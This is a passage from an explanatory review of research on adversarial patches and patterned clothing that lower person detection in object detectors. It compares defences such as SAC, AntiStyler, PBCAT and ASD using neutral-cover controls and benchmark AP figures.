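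Real detectors don't simply add points for body parts. One of their candidate boxes may fit tightly around the face, but the features inside that box can still depend on pixels outside it, so a pattern just below the chin may affect the score for the face. Region growing can avoid this by cropping the image to the face.

A detector's ability to find a person from the face alone helps against an adversarial patch only if the defence keeps the patch's pattern out of the detector's input or weakens its effect. A test with a plain obstacle measures that ability, but doesn't show how well the detector will work against an adversarial pattern of the same size.

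### Separating the cover from the pattern

Measuring the effect of a patch's pattern requires a comparison with a neutral patch of the same size in the same place. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) included such a control, a patch of random noise, in its test on INRIA-Person. The test used the detector's own boxes on the unpatched images as labels, so AP without a patch was 100% by definition. The noise patch lowered it to 87.1%.

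The effect can be much larger. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), which is about aircraft seen from above, AP was 94.0% without a patch. A large optimised patch reduced it to 5.6%, while random noise of the same size reduced it to 52.3%. Cover therefore accounted for 41.7 of the 88.4 points lost, and the pattern for the other 46.7. Without the noise control, the whole loss would have seemed to come from the pattern.

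The control also sets a fairer target for defences that blank out the patch. Even a perfect mask leaves the object covered, so the share of the avoidable loss that a defence recovers is roughly

(AP with the defence − AP under attack) / (AP with a neutral cover − AP under attack)

If a defence raised AP for the aircraft from 5.6% to 50%, AP would still be far below the original 94%, but the defence would have recovered 95% of what blanking could be expected to restore (44.4 of 46.7 points). A more accurate mask could add very little, so to improve further, developers would need a detector that is better at finding partly hidden aircraft.

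The choice of neutral cover matters too. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, tested 28 detectors with squares of noise and of various greys. Each square was three-quarters as wide as the shorter side of the person's box. In the example above, it would be 60 pixels wide and cover 22.5% of the box. Noise had a negligible effect on INRIA-Person but a much larger one on COCO, which the researchers suggest is because COCO's images are more complex. Many people in COCO are also partly hidden already, so a cover may leave very little of them in view.

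All 28 detectors were sensitive to a medium grey. Bayer and colleagues suspect that this comes from training, because developers often pad images with the same grey and the detectors may have learned that grey areas never contain an object. A grey board might therefore reduce detection more than an ordinary obstacle of the same size, so researchers should try several neutral covers before attributing a drop in detection to occlusion.

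Tests of optimised clothing textures need two controls. The first is a random texture covering the same area, as in Zhang and colleagues' test, which shows that wearing patterned clothes isn't enough to hide someone. The random texture left the outline of the arms and legs visible, so it removed much less evidence of a person than a board would. Measuring how well the detector would do if a defence blanked out the clothes requires a second control, in which the clothing region is plain black or covered by a rectangle.

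In their tests, SAC lowered AP on the *random* clothes from 88.5% to 48.5%. It probably mistook the texture for a patch and removed parts of the person. If so, the detector often failed once the clothes were gone, even though no adversarial pattern was present. AP also fell with FCOS, a one-stage detector, from 63.7% to 29.6%.

### When the mask is the problem and when the body is

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* measured how well each of 11 defences located the patch and how well the detector then found the person. It reports that the defences located larger patches more accurately but protected the detector less well against them. This would be expected if larger patches left too little of the body visible for the detector to find the person.

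Another explanation is that an accurate mask can still leave a lot of a large patch uncovered. In the example box, the standard patch has an area of about 1,860 pixels and the enlarged one about 4,180. A mask that covers 80% of the smaller patch leaves about 370 pixels exposed, while one that covers 90% of the larger patch leaves about 420. The benchmark doesn't include a neutral cover of each size, so it can't separate these two explanations.

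Across 11 detectors, person AP averaged 30.7% under attack without a defence. NutNet raised it to 76.5%, PAD to 76.1%, NAPGuard to 75.9% and SAC to 60.9%. On images without patches, the detectors averaged 92.7%, so even the best defence left a gap of about 16 points. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because the patch still hides part of the person.

A retraining experiment shows that poor masks caused many of the failures. The researchers retrained SAC on their large collection of patches and tested it on two kinds left out of the training. Against one, a rectangular patch from a study of adversarial "cloaks", person AP rose from 4.2% to 71.3%. Against the other, designed for T-shirts, it rose from 34.3% to 64.5%. The patches were the same as before retraining, so enough of the body must already have been visible for many of these people to be found.

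Masks can also remove too much. PAD did very well on digital images but fell behind several other defences in tests with printed patches, because it often misidentified people as patches. Masking a whole person removes even the parts of the body that the patch left visible. Defences can also reduce accuracy on images without a patch by removing ordinary content. NutNet lowered AP on these images by 3.3 points and LGS by 6.1, while SAC and NAPGuard hardly changed it.

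How the program filled the mask mattered less. Black worked better than grey for most defences, and repainting gave mixed results. Grey's weaker results fit what Bayer and colleagues found, although the benchmark paper describes the overall effect of the filling as small.

### Finding patches by their texture

*AntiStyler* (Yankelev, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) locates patches with a method borrowed from style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of another picture. Style transfer represents style by recording which visual features tend to occur together, regardless of where they are. The researchers found that adversarial regions resemble random noise by this measure, so their program changes the image to make its style less like noise, then masks the pixels that changed most. It needs no training and processes 10 to 12 images per second.

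Against three kinds of patch on COCO, *AntiStyler* raised Faster R-CNN's mAP from 17–23% to 33–38%. It lowered mAP by at most half a point on images without a patch. ObjectSeeker reached 28–31% in the same patch test but took about 4 seconds per image.

These scores depend partly on how the researchers chose the images. To exclude images in which the patch merely blocked the view, they checked whether a black mask over the patch changed the detector's output. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the pattern, but it also leaves out cases where the detector misses the object with or without the mask, which even a perfect mask can't fix. The results are therefore little help in estimating how often a patch covers too much of an object for the detector to find it.

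The patches in the COCO test were also small. They were 30 to 50% as wide as the shorter side of the object's box, or about 4 to 10% of the area of a box of 80 by 200 pixels. The program's settings appear to start the mask from only the 1% of pixels that changed most on COCO, and about 4% on INRIA-Person, before filters expand it. That might be too little for a whole outfit on someone close to the camera.

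The defence worked less well against patches that look like ordinary pictures. On INRIA-Person, it raised Faster R-CNN's score from 45.6% to 82.0% against one printable patch, but only from 53.1% to 57.3% against a natural-looking one. For DETR, a transformer-based detector, the defence lowered the score against that same natural-looking patch from 46.5% to 41.6%, presumably because the masks hid useful parts of the image and left much of the pattern in place.

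### Training the detector to resist the pattern

Adversarial training avoids removing too much of the image because it leaves the image unchanged. A detector that resists the pattern can still use the outline of the body underneath, which is especially useful when the pattern is on clothing.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, trained detectors on COCO images altered in two ways. Each object had a 50% chance of receiving a small adversarial patch, and a much fainter pattern covered the whole image. Training on the patches helps the detector cope with strong local changes. The faint pattern is meant to prepare it for attacks that cover a larger area, without destroying the object's appearance.

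Simply using larger patches in training did not work. Li and colleagues tried squares with edges of about 0.28, 0.42 and 0.57 times the diagonal of the object's box, with adversarial content in only half of each square. In the example box these would be 61, 91 and 122 pixels wide, so the largest is wider than the person. Training with the largest squares instead of the smallest reduced AP from 78.3% to 63.4% against an ordinary patch, and from 50.8% to 24.6% against clothes with a repeating pattern. They suggest that the larger patches destroyed too much information about the object.

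*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) combines adversarial training with masking. Its method, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), measures how strongly brightness varies at several scales, from fine texture to broad shapes, and blurs regions where the variation is unusually strong. An attacker can avoid the mask by using a fainter pattern, but adversarial training makes the detector more resistant to such patterns.

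The table gives person AP for Faster R-CNN, with every defence tested against an adaptive attack. PBCAT's scores come from a separate paper that used nearly the same tests. The T-shirt patch covers more of the body than the ordinary patch, and the last two columns show results for clothes on a rendered figure.

| Defence | No attack | Ordinary patch | T-shirt patch | Clothes, repeating pattern | Clothes, camouflage pattern |
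|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.0 | 8.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial training with faint patterns only | 96.0 | 55.5 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| ASD mask only | 96.3 | 58.8 | 60.2 | 15.9 | 4.7 |
| ASD mask and adversarial training | 96.1 | 88.0 | 62.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | – | 60.2 | 56.4 |

For the T-shirt patch, nearly all of the improvement comes from the mask. For the repeating pattern on clothes, neither the mask nor the training works well alone, but together they raise AP to 70.1%. So covering most of the body with a pattern doesn't make someone impossible to detect. The detector may be finding these people from the head, from the outline of the blurred clothes or from both, but it isn't possible to tell which from the scores.

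ASD also has to limit how much it masks. When it looks for broader variations in brightness, it can find larger patches, but it may also mistake the person's outline for a pattern. When the detector used a single masked image, AP against the ordinary patch was 81.5% with two scales and 59.0% with five. A detector can't find an object that the defence has masked completely, so Zhang, Chang and colleagues run it on four versions of the image, one unmasked and three with increasingly broad masks, and combine the boxes. This increases the running time from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds per image.

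Both defences are less reliable on other detectors. Against the repeating pattern, PBCAT's AP was 55.1% on FCOS but 16.8% on DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector. Against the camouflage pattern, it was 26.0% on FCOS and 56.8% on DN-DETR. ASD with adversarial training reached an AP of 31.8% against the camouflage pattern on FCOS.

The clothes in these tests also had design restrictions, since one pattern had to repeat and the other had to look like camouflage. The clothes from the 2025 study by Zhang, Hu and colleagues had neither restriction, and they reduced an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN to an AP of 6.0%. A similar detector scored an AP of 29.1% and 39.6% against the restricted patterns. PBCAT and ASD might therefore score well below 55 to 70% against the less restricted clothes.

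Results on real video were more encouraging, but the attack was weaker because the clothes had been designed to fool the undefended detector. On 192 frames for each of the two kinds of clothing, ASD with adversarial training reached an AP of 100%. Adversarial training alone reached 99% on one kind and 100% on the other.

Newer detectors may be less vulnerable. Without any defence, RF-DETR, a recent transformer-based detector, kept an AP of 72.7% against the ordinary patch, about twice Faster R-CNN's, and ASD's mask raised it to 89.2%. Zhang, Chang and colleagues report no result for RF-DETR against clothing, where the pattern covers far more of the body.
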